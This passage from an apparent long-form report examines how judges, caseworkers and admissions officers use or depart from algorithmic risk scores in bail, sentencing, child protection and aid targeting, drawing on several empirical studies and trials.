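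Measuring benefit also requires choosing an outcome, so the problem of choosing a target remains. *Cash versus Kind (2021)* compared a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash payments. It used machine learning to identify households for whom one form of aid worked better than the other, but the households that did better on one outcome were not generally those that did better on another. Matching households to the aid that suited them was promising for a policymaker with a narrow objective but offered only modest gains in general welfare. An agency that switches from predicting which students will drop out to predicting whose grades tutoring would raise most is now estimating the benefit of tutoring, but it may still overlook students whom tutoring would help in other ways.

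### Need as a reason to help

People in great need may deserve priority even if others would gain more. One reason is that the same gain can matter more to someone who has less. A $100 gain raises the income of a household living on $500 a year by 20 percent, while a larger gain of $150 raises the income of a household living on $1,000 a year by only 15 percent.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, a working paper, built this idea into a study of cash transfers to poor households in rural Kenya. They used data on 4,749 eligible households to predict how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would add. The half predicted to be poorest consumed 45 percent less per person than the half predicted to gain most. But the money raised consumption by 64 percent more in the half that gained most. The researchers then valued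 each household's gain as

W(Y(0) + gain) − W(Y(0))

Here Y is consumption, and W converts it into welfare. An extra dollar adds less to W as a household gets richer, and the more sharply W flattens, the more the planner favours the poor. In the published version, Haushofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing households solely by how poor they are is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. A planner with more moderate preferences would still take poverty into account.

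In Sharma and Wilder's simulated estimates, where ranking by benefit worked at all, a policymaker typically had to care at least 4.5 times as much about a person at the 75th percentile of risk as about one at the 25th for ranking by risk to be the better choice. Whether that preference is extreme is a moral question. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value (2022)* offers a way to make such weights explicit by working backwards from the people a programme selects to the values that would justify selecting them.

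No weighting of gains will satisfy someone who thinks the worst-off have a claim to help regardless of its effect on the total. Sharma and Wilder accept that their comparison assumes the aim is to improve outcomes, and that a policymaker who rejects this may do better to rank people directly by vulnerability. Ranking by gain also raises a problem of fairness. The poorest people may gain least because they lack credit, skills or customers, which may also be why they are poor. In Kenya, the households that gained most tended to have middle-aged heads, while those headed by young or old people were more often among the poorest. Ranking by gain alone would pass over many of these poorer households because of the same disadvantages that put them in need.

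This is a good argument for helping people in need, but a weaker one for giving them help that does little for them. A student who left college because of debt may have a stronger claim to the university's help than one who forgot a form, but a text message about the form is a poor way to help the student in debt. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government could give cash to the households that would gain most from it while working to remove the barriers that keep the poorest from benefiting.

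## What judges, caseworkers and admissions officers weigh that a score leaves out

Most agencies that use risk scores leave the final decision to a person, who often goes against the score. We can learn little about whether these departures are wise by counting them, because people have different reasons for them. A caseworker may have *extra information about the target*, such as that a grandmother has moved in to look after the children. A judge may have *another legitimate aim*, such as keeping a parent at home. Either may also make an *error*, such as reading too much into a defendant's scowl.

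Records of the target outcome can help to distinguish extra information from error, because someone with useful extra information will predict the outcome better than the model does, and someone making errors will predict it worse. But a person who is also pursuing another aim will do worse on the target too, so if that aim isn't recorded, their good judgement about it can look like error.

### How a consistent judge can look mistaken

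A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial has to compare two costs. Write *p* for the probability that the defendant will do harm if released, and *h* for how bad that harm would be. Write *c* for the cost of detention, which includes the defendant's lost freedom and wages and the effect on anyone who depends on them. A judge who wants to keep the total cost low will detain the defendant if

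*p* × *h* > *c*

A risk score estimates only *p*. Suppose *h* is 10 for two defendants, one of whom is the sole carer for two young children.

| Defendant | Risk (*p*) | Expected harm if released (*p* × *h*) | Cost of detention (*c*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole carer | 30% | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Other defendant | 25% | 2.5 | 2 | Detain |

The judge applied the same rule to both defendants. Dividing by *h* shows that the judge detains people whose risk exceeds *c* / *h*. That threshold is 40 percent for the carer and 20 percent for the other defendant. An observer who knows only the risks would see the judge release the more dangerous defendant and jail the safer one.

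If the court ranked the two by risk and jailed the carer instead, expected harm would fall from 3 to 2.5 (17 percent), with the same number of people in jail. But with the burden of detention included, the total would rise from 5 to 6.5. A simulation that counted only the harm would show an improvement. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) calls this problem *omitted payoff bias*. The researchers took it seriously because their own study of bail in New York City, the most influential comparison of judges with an algorithm, was open to the same objection.

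### Bail decisions in New York

Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues chose failure to appear as the outcome to predict. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record but not their race.

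Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those they released missed court. The judges might have known these defendants were risky but thought only a higher risk justified jail, so these figures alone don't show that they misjudged anyone.

To test this, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They noticed that this is a problem only for defendants whom judges jailed and a new policy would release. If the policy would jail someone whom a judge released, the records show whether that would have prevented a missed court date.

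Kleinberg and colleagues began with defendants whom lenient judges had released. Cases went to whichever judge was working that day, so lenient and strict judges at the same courthouse saw similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had ranked defendants by risk as the model did and only tolerated less risk, the extra people they jailed should all have come from the riskiest 12 percent. Only a third did, and the rest came from throughout the risk distribution.

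By jailing these extra people, the stricter judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent, but jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. This comparison could mislead if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting warning signs missing from the data, because the model's result would then depend on their skill. In that case, the people they released should have behaved better than similar people released by stricter judges, but the researchers found no such difference.

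They then simulated a more ambitious policy, in which the model ranks every defendant and courts follow the ranking. They assumed that people whom judges had jailed would have missed court dates at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. In the simulation, the policy could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

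The assumption about jailed defendants makes the model look better than it is if judges jailed people because of danger signs that the data don't record, such as a gang tattoo. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation under the harshest assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The gains shrank to about 14 percent fewer missed court dates, or 19 percent fewer people in jail. Selective labels could therefore account for much, but not all, of the simulated gain.

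### What the New York tests leave open

A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent more violence. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by counting other outcomes under the policy that ranked defendants by their risk of missing court and kept the number in jail the same.

| Outcome | Change compared with judges' decisions |
|---|---|
| Missed court dates | −24.7% |
| Re-arrest for any offence | −11.1% |
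| Re-arrest for a violent offence | −15% |
| Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% |

Every outcome improved, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse a judge considers a robbery than a missed court date. Ranking defendants by their risk of the most serious violence would instead have reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 57.3 percent, with slightly fewer missed court dates than under the judges' decisions. These figures have the usual weakness of arrest records, but that weakness seems unlikely to reverse all of them.

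The researchers also considered racial fairness. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 percent of the people judges jailed and 90.1 percent of those the model would jail. When the researchers stopped the model from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage. To check whether judges had released risky defendants only because the jail was full, they required the model to match the city's release rate in each three-month period, and the gains were similar.

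In terms of the rule above, the tests on violence concern differences in *h*, the harm a defendant might do. None measures differences in *c*, the cost of detaining a particular person, because the data did not include employment or family circumstances. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and offer indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have had no reason to change.

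That argument is weak because a judge who detains when *p* × *h* exceeds *c* should change some decisions after receiving a better estimate of *p*, even while still giving full weight to a defendant's children. The experiment suggests that judges' estimates of risk could be improved, or that judges defer to official guidelines, but it doesn't show that they had no other aims.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whom judges would jail, using the same recorded facts as the first. Jailing people according to this model's predictions led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' real decisions, and achieved about half the gain of jailing by predicted risk. The researchers concluded that the unrecorded factors that had swayed judges, perhaps a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, were noise. But judges who released some defendants because they had children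 would produce the same pattern. Having children isn't among the recorded facts and may have little to do with whether a defendant comes to court, yet it could still be a good reason for release.

However, judges' other aims would have to be very strong to explain all their decisions. Suppose a judge releases someone with a 56 percent chance of missing court and jails someone with a 15 percent chance, which is about the average among released defendants. If a missed court date is equally bad in both cases, the judge is consistent only if detention would harm the first person at least 3.7 times as much as the second. That is plausible for a sole carer, but much less so for nearly half of the riskiest defendants in New York. The judges were probably making real errors, but the 24.7 percent figure measures a reduction in missed court dates, and the gain to society could be smaller.

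Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because judges are supposed to have few aims there other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts. They say it would be foolish to conclude that an algorithm could improve sentencing just because it predicts reoffending, since a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse.

### Leniency towards the young in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. The score adds up points for facts such as age, employment and criminal record to predict whether someone will be convicted of a new felony within three years. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the form given to judges recommended an alternative punishment for people with scores in the lowest quarter. Judges didn't have to follow the recommendation.

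Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who were eligible for a score with others who weren't, before and after the score's introduction. Judges responded to the score. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges accepted only 44 percent of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. Overall incarceration did not change. Reoffending did not reliably fall, and the main estimate was that it rose by about one percentage point.

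Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of this disappointing result to judges' leniency towards the young. Among people with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from incarceration. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so almost every risk tool gives age a lot of weight. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, a law article, attributes roughly 60 percent of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending to age. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. A judge can weigh this against the risk of reoffending, but a risk score counts youth only against the defendant.

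Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the tool completely. Defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, whereas the real increase was 4 points. In the version published in 2024, they add that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall, so by sparing young defendants, judges also gave up some of the tool's benefits.

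The researchers also looked for signs that judges had extra information about risk. They built another risk score from defendants' records, using a more flexible method, and found that it couldn't explain when judges departed from the official one. Judges might still have known something about risk that the records omit, but leniency towards the young is a simpler explanation for much of what they did.

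This only partly explains why reoffending did not fall. Even the researchers' best predictions accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, so judges may have learned little from the official score that they didn't already know. Judges also used the score less after the first few years.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies, including the one in New York, may have overestimated judges' errors. A reluctance to jail teenagers probably affects bail decisions too. Kleinberg and colleagues' model used age as an input, so some of its simulated gain may come from jailing more young people. That counts against the model only if bail judges are entitled to be lenient towards the young.

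### When the law allows only one aim

According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the law in one large mid-Atlantic city lets bail judges consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who follows this law must apply the same risk threshold to everyone. A defendant's children, for example, can count only if they make the defendant more or less likely to commit misconduct.

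The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges went against 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

A lenient judge will release more risky people than a strict one, so comparing their misconduct rates directly would confuse leniency with poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

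difference = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

The last term requires outcomes for some people whom judges jailed, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers solved it by using the differences between judges. For defendants with risk scores below a given cut-off, they plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a line through these points and extended it to where a judge would release everyone in the group. Because judges saw similar defendants, the line's value there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including people whom most judges jailed. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

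By this measure, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 69 percent of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. Ten percent of judges did better than the algorithm.

Judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm barely changed, at 91 percent. The researchers also checked whether the weaker judges were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, but the judges who predicted misconduct better tended to have smaller racial gaps in their release decisions. When the researchers divided cases by the defendant's race, age or education, or by the seriousness of the charge, in every group at least 74 percent of judges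 did worse than the algorithm. If judges had done badly only because they applied a more generous threshold to young people, they should have matched the algorithm among young people alone.

These checks are stronger than the ones in New York, but they still can't identify a judge who makes exceptions for carers or for people who would lose their jobs. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge would be failing to do what the law requires, but might still be judging risk accurately. Even people who think the law is too narrow and the judge is right to care about the children should hesitate to rely on individual judges to correct it, since what happens to the children would then depend on whether their parent's judge was willing to depart from the law.

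The study also suggests how the better judges outperformed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges and another to imitate the weaker ones, using only facts that the algorithm used. The two models performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the two groups differed in how they used other information. For example, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained a pretrial officer's warning about, for example, a threat to a victim, although these warnings did predict misconduct.

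### What caseworkers know about a family

Child protection caseworkers have much more information than a risk score contains. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which ones to investigate. The county had recently introduced a tool that scores children from 1 to 20, based on the probability that the authorities will remove them from their home within two years. In a randomized trial, some teams saw the score after their initial discussion.

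The tool used 460 facts from child welfare and public benefits records, but nothing from the new report. In one case, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother. A caseworker said that without the family's history the score would have been 1, because the tool had no information about the injury. Caseworkers also considered who had made the report. They tended to trust doctors and police officers, and were more doubtful about adults going through a divorce.

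Much of this is extra information about whether a child is in danger. Caseworkers also consider what an investigation would achieve. They decided against investigating four reports, explaining that a social worker was already in contact with the family or that a parent had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. A score showing a high risk of removal could well be accurate for a child in such a family, but a new investigation might add little to the help already under way.

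Timescale matters too. A parent who has just stopped taking medication may pose an immediate danger that old records can't reveal, while a family with a long history of reports may have a high score because of problems the agency has already investigated. Caseworkers decided not to investigate one report with a score of 19, partly because the concerns about the parents' drug use were old. That may have been sensible, but past drug use could also signal future danger, and the transcripts don't show what happened to the child.

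Some of the caseworkers' reasoning was mistaken. They often assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score, although the tool didn't use them. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score whom the authorities later removed, but caseworkers discussed only the score and dismissed mid-range scores as useless. They looked for faults in the tool when a score disagreed with their decision, but never questioned a score that matched it.

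A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a report of physical abuse lacked crucial details, and a score of 16 led the team to take the uncertainty more seriously. In the other, the team had decided not to act on a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but a score of 20 led them to alert the colleagues handling it. Across the reports that Eiermann and colleagues analysed, the score was not significantly associated with the decision to investigate.

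This lack of association could mean that caseworkers were responding to immediate dangers that have little to do with removal over the next two years, or that they were deciding inconsistently. The study can't separate these explanations because it recorded what caseworkers said but not how the children fared. The caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts are better evidence of what the tool omits than of whether caseworkers use that information well.

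### Reading a whole application

Many selective American universities practise *holistic review*, in which admissions officers read an applicant's whole file, including essays, recommendations and information about the applicant's school and family, rather than adding up a score. They openly pursue several aims, which makes their decisions especially hard to evaluate. Angelova and colleagues note that their method would run into difficulty in college admissions for this reason. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a rule that improves on one narrow aspect of admissions may not improve the result overall.

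Admissions officers often consider the circumstances in which an applicant earned their grades. One possible reason is that those circumstances help predict the applicant's future grades. An applicant who got a B in physics while working 20 hours a week may do better at university than the transcript suggests. A university could test this by taking enrolled students with the same predicted grade average and checking whether those who had held jobs earned higher grades than predicted.

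But the officer may believe that someone who has overcome hardship deserves a place even if their grades will be no better than predicted. Grades can't show whether that is right, because it is a view about what admissions are for. Unless the university says which reason its officers should use, it can't tell whether they are using it well.

An applicant's value to the university can also depend on who else gets in. Suppose a university's orchestra has no oboist, and the admissions office would accept a predicted grade average 0.4 points lower to get one. A second oboist would be worth only 0.1 points. The office should then admit an oboist with a predicted average of 3.3 ahead of a non-musician with 3.6, but only if it hasn't already admitted another oboist. A committee can take this into account as it builds a class, but a model that scores each applicant without considering who else is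 admitted can't, however many outcomes its developers add to the target.

This flexibility also makes it easy to justify a poor decision. The admissions officers at elite private colleges whose non-academic ratings favoured applicants from rich families could have said they were looking for qualities that measures of later success don't record. Researchers can compare bail judges by the one aim that the law allows, but holistic review has no such agreed measure, so universities will find it harder to identify their best and worst admissions officers.

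### The cost of inconsistency

Even when people have good reasons to depart from a score, they may apply those reasons unevenly. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges saw similar defendants, but their release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent. Whether a sole carer is released or jailed might therefore depend on which judge hears the case.

Some of the variation in release decisions had nothing to do with the defendant. Judges sometimes heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates barely changed. No plausible aim of the bail system justifies jailing one defendant because of what an unrelated defendant did.

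The discretion that let Virginia judges spare young defendants also let them treat people differently by race. When a defendant's score was too high for an alternative punishment to be recommended, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant one to a Black defendant than to a White defendant with the same score and guideline sentence. After the score was introduced, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to White defendants' in the courts where it seemed to have the most influence. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to Black defendants' higher scores and partly to judges' greater leniency towards White defendants with high scores.

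Discretion is easiest to defend when people have extra information and their results show that they use it well. The better bail judges meet that standard, and their success doesn't seem to be luck. If a judge's misconduct rate was one percentage point higher than the algorithm's in the first half of the judge's cases, it was about 0.7 points higher on average in the second half. However, Angelova and colleagues caution that the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, which makes it hard for a court to give those judges more freedom than the rest.

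When people depart from a score to serve an aim it doesn't measure, the measured outcome can't show whether they were right, so they need to give reasons. Virginia required judges to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but not a decision to reject a recommended alternative punishment and impose an ordinary guideline sentence. A written reason would at least indicate whether the judge doubted the risk score or thought the crime deserved jail. It might not be the real reason, but others could compare it with the reasons the same judge gave in similar cases.

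Once officials have identified an aim they want every judge to pursue, they can write it into the rules. For example, a legislature could let bail courts set a higher risk threshold for detaining sole carers, which would protect carers who happen to appear before a strict judge. But no list of exceptions will cover every case. A rule for sole carers might leave out a defendant who shares the care of a disabled child with an elderly parent. A judge could notice that, so there is still a case for letting judges sometimes depart from even a carefully written rule.

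## How seeing a score changes the decision

People may give a consideration more weight once someone has put a number on it, so showing a judge a risk score could weaken the influence of aims that the target omits. Agencies that use risk scores often say that the score is only advice, and a judge who sees that a defendant is likely to miss court can still release them to look after their children. But the children's needs could count for less once the judge has seen the score, even though nobody has told the judge to ignore them.

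In the rule *p* × *h* > *c*, a score should improve the judge's estimate of *p*, the probability of harm, without changing *h*, how bad that harm would be, or *c*, how bad detention would be. Suppose a judge used to detain sole carers only if their risk exceeded 40 percent, but after a year of seeing scores detains them at 30 percent. Nothing about the carers or their children has changed, so the judge is in effect giving them less weight relative to missed court dates.

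### Estimating risk and weighing it

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) divides a decision into two stages. A person first estimates the risk from the facts of the case, then weighs that estimate against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. People who favour risk tools usually assume that a score affects only the estimate. If it also affects the weighing, it changes public policy without debate.

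Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't show which stage has changed. Suppose people think a group of defendants has a 30 percent risk and detain 40 percent of them. After seeing scores, they think the risk is 40 percent and detain 60 percent. The whole increase might come from the higher estimate. To find out, a researcher needs to know how many defendants people would detain at a perceived risk of 40 percent if they had seen no score. Write D₀(*r*) for the share they detain at perceived risk *r* without scores, and D₁(*r*) for the share with scores. Then

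D₁(40%) − D₀(30%) = [D₀(40%) − D₀(30%)] + [D₁(40%) − D₀(40%)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new estimate, and the second is the effect of weighing the same risk differently. If people who don't see scores detain half of the defendants they consider a 40 percent risk, each bracket accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points.

Earlier experiments had not separated changes in how risky judges thought defendants were from changes in how much judges thought risk should matter. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate poor defendants and less likely to incarcerate better-off ones. Either kind of change could explain this result.

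Green and Chen ran an online experiment with 2,140 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiment simulated decisions about pretrial release and about government loans for home improvements. Lending also involves competing aims, because a government wants borrowers to repay but wants to support applicants on low incomes. The researchers modelled how likely participants were to detain a defendant or reject an applicant at each level of perceived risk, and tested whether seeing a score changed this relationship.

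The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but they also changed how participants weighed risk in both settings. In the bail setting, participants became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan setting, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 percent.

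Both percentages measure only the effect of the changed weighing, which is part of the effect of showing people a score. The bail figure is about the gap between racial groups, so it doesn't measure how many more people participants detained overall. It is small whether it means a 1.9 percent increase or 1.9 percentage points. The loan figure is more troubling, because a government that cut a loan programme by 8.3 percent would normally have to defend the cut in public, and here the cut came from showing participants a forecast.

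The participants were not judges or loan officers, and their answers did not send any real defendant to jail. Experienced officials may have firmer views about how to balance risk against other aims, which could make them harder to sway. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as everyone else, and that lay participants in similar experiments have used risk scores much as judges do. This is a reason to take the effect seriously, but it doesn't establish that the percentages would be the same in a courtroom. The experiment shows that a score can change how people weigh risk, but field studies are needed to find out whether it does so in practice.

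### Recommendations and blame

Many tools also recommend what to do. Unlike a forecast, a recommendation involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies the effect of recommendations separately from that of forecasts.

Kentucky judges were already receiving information about each defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. This is the more lenient choice, because defendants who must pay money bail stay in jail until they can find the money. High-risk defendants received no such recommendation, and the risk information stayed the same.

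The recommendation made judges more lenient even though they already had the same information about risk, which suggests that it did more than inform them. Albright compared the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants over the same period, and found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent. Lenient decisions also rose by about 50 percent in a separate comparison of defendants close to the cut-off, which adjusted for differences that had existed there before June 2011.

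Albright argues that the recommendation changed judges' decisions by reducing their risk of being blamed. A judge may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, but a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges might also have changed their decisions because they respected the legislature's view of how much risk to tolerate.

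If judges did want protection from blame, the recommendation made them less concerned with their own reputations, which should play no part in a bail decision. This suggests that official advice can sometimes bring decisions closer to the goal by changing what officials could be blamed for. But the same effect could harm defendants. If a tool recommended detaining a sole carer, a judge who released the carer anyway would bear all the blame if something went wrong.

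The new recommendation also seems to have given judges less cover in some places than in others. Black defendants benefited less from it than White defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Giving judges the same advice about defendants with the same score therefore widened the racial gap in lenient bail.

### Fewer injuries in Larimer County

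*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one of the largest randomized trials of scores with real child protection staff. The trial took place in Larimer County, Colorado, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs a similar tool in Pennsylvania.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Their tool, like the Douglas County tool, scored each child from 1 to 20 on the probability of removal from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection, not on the new allegation. The researchers randomly chose which families would have a score, and each family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. When a score was available, a team member read it out after the team heard the allegation and before they discussed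 what to do.

The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports over 17 months. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which neither the tool nor the agency had produced. They looked at six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without scores | Change with scores | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
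| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

Injury admissions fell by about three for every 100 children. All six measures improved, but none of the changes is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level. On an index that combines the six, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant (*p* = 0.046). The proportion of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell by 60 percent. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial, but they did not plan in advance how to combine them or to examine the worst 1 percent. The evidence that the score protected children is therefore good but not conclusive.

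Workers consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could, but seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without scores. One reason may be that the agency already knew many of the families with high scores. During the previous year, it had investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have achieved little.

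With scores, teams chose different children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate later had less harm in their hospital records than those passed over without scores, which suggests that teams left fewer endangered children without a visit. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without scores. The investigators had not seen the scores, so they were probably not just looking harder for injuries in high-scoring children.

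A possible explanation comes from the meeting notes. When a score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words that distinguished past events from new ones. Harm fell mainly in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized a long family history, which left workers more time to consider how the new allegation fitted into it. Being reminded of the family's history might have had much the same effect, whatever the score was.

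On this account, the score led workers to pay more attention to facts it left out, contrary to the worry that a score will displace everything else. Caseworkers may have been better able to use the score than Green and Chen's participants, because they had information they knew the tool lacked and had to agree on a decision with colleagues.

Seeing the score may also have made decisions fairer. When teams couldn't see it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores, but when they could see it, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

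Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, whatever the workers thought. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would have reduced harm no more than letting workers use the score as they saw fit. It would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 when they could. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would therefore have prevented much less harm once workers could see the scores.

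### Smaller effects in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a similar trial in Douglas County, Colorado, where Eiermann and colleagues transcribed caseworkers' discussions. The score had small effects on how staff worked. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that it reduced the time spent on each report by about 5 percent. Eiermann and colleagues describe the effect on decisions as slight, because teams with scores investigated somewhat more high-risk reports but did not dismiss more low-risk ones. They suggest that caseworkers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. That resembles the caution Green and Chen found among lenders, though we can't tell from the trial whether workers changed their estimates of risk or how they weighed the two errors.

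It is unknown whether children were any safer. Grimon and Mills explain that the pandemic disrupted the trial and that its method of randomization made later outcomes hard to compare. The trial assigned scores to teams on particular days instead of to families, so a family whose first report went to a team without a score could easily get a score the next time, and many families in the comparison group would eventually have received the same treatment.

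The two counties also differed in when teams saw the score. Douglas County's teams looked at it only after reaching an initial view, and tended to explain it away if it disagreed with that view. Larimer County's teams saw it before their main discussion, when it could still affect which questions they asked. The timing could help explain why the score seemed to matter more in Larimer County, but no trial has compared the two arrangements.

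### More foster placements in Northampton County

Workers relied on the score more heavily in a recent trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors could consult a score alongside the usual records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to scores increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

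In 2021, the county commissioned a tool to help screen calls. The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* described the target as the long-term likelihood that a child would be involved with child welfare services. The trial concerned decisions about investigations, so its score may have had a different target. If the target was any future involvement, a foster placement would itself count as the predicted outcome.

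An agency can't judge a tool that predicts foster care placement by whether placements rise or fall. Suppose staff without scores place 30 of every 100 high-risk children in foster care, and staff with scores place 36. The other six might be children in serious danger whom staff would otherwise have missed, or children who could have stayed safely at home but whose high scores alarmed staff. Either way, the tool's forecasts would look more accurate, because more of the children it rated as high risk ended up in care. A fall in placements would be just as hard to interpret, since families might have received help in time or staff might have overlooked real danger.

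Some agencies reduce this problem by limiting who sees the score. In Larimer and Allegheny counties, staff use the score to decide whether to investigate, but the investigators who visit the family don't see it. The score can still affect placement by determining which families get a visit, but it can't directly influence an investigator deciding whether to remove a child.

An evaluation also needs an outcome that the agency doesn't control. The fall in later maltreatment reports in Northampton is more informative than the rise in placements, and it suggests that at least some children were safer. But reports depend on who sees a child and what they decide to report. In Larimer County, repeat reports from the police, which tend to be reliable, fell by 12.5 percent, while those from schools rose by 7.6 percent. Both changes could easily have been due to chance. Children in foster care also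 spend less time with parents who might otherwise have been reported, so the additional placements might explain some of the fall in Northampton.

Larimer's hospital records avoid much of this difficulty, but they don't show what a child loses by being separated from their parents. An agency that placed many more children in care could reduce injuries and still leave some of those children worse off. The Larimer trial found no detectable change in the number of children removed from home, but only 2 percent of children were removed during the trial, so it could have missed even a large effect.

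### Have caseworkers adopted the score as their aim?

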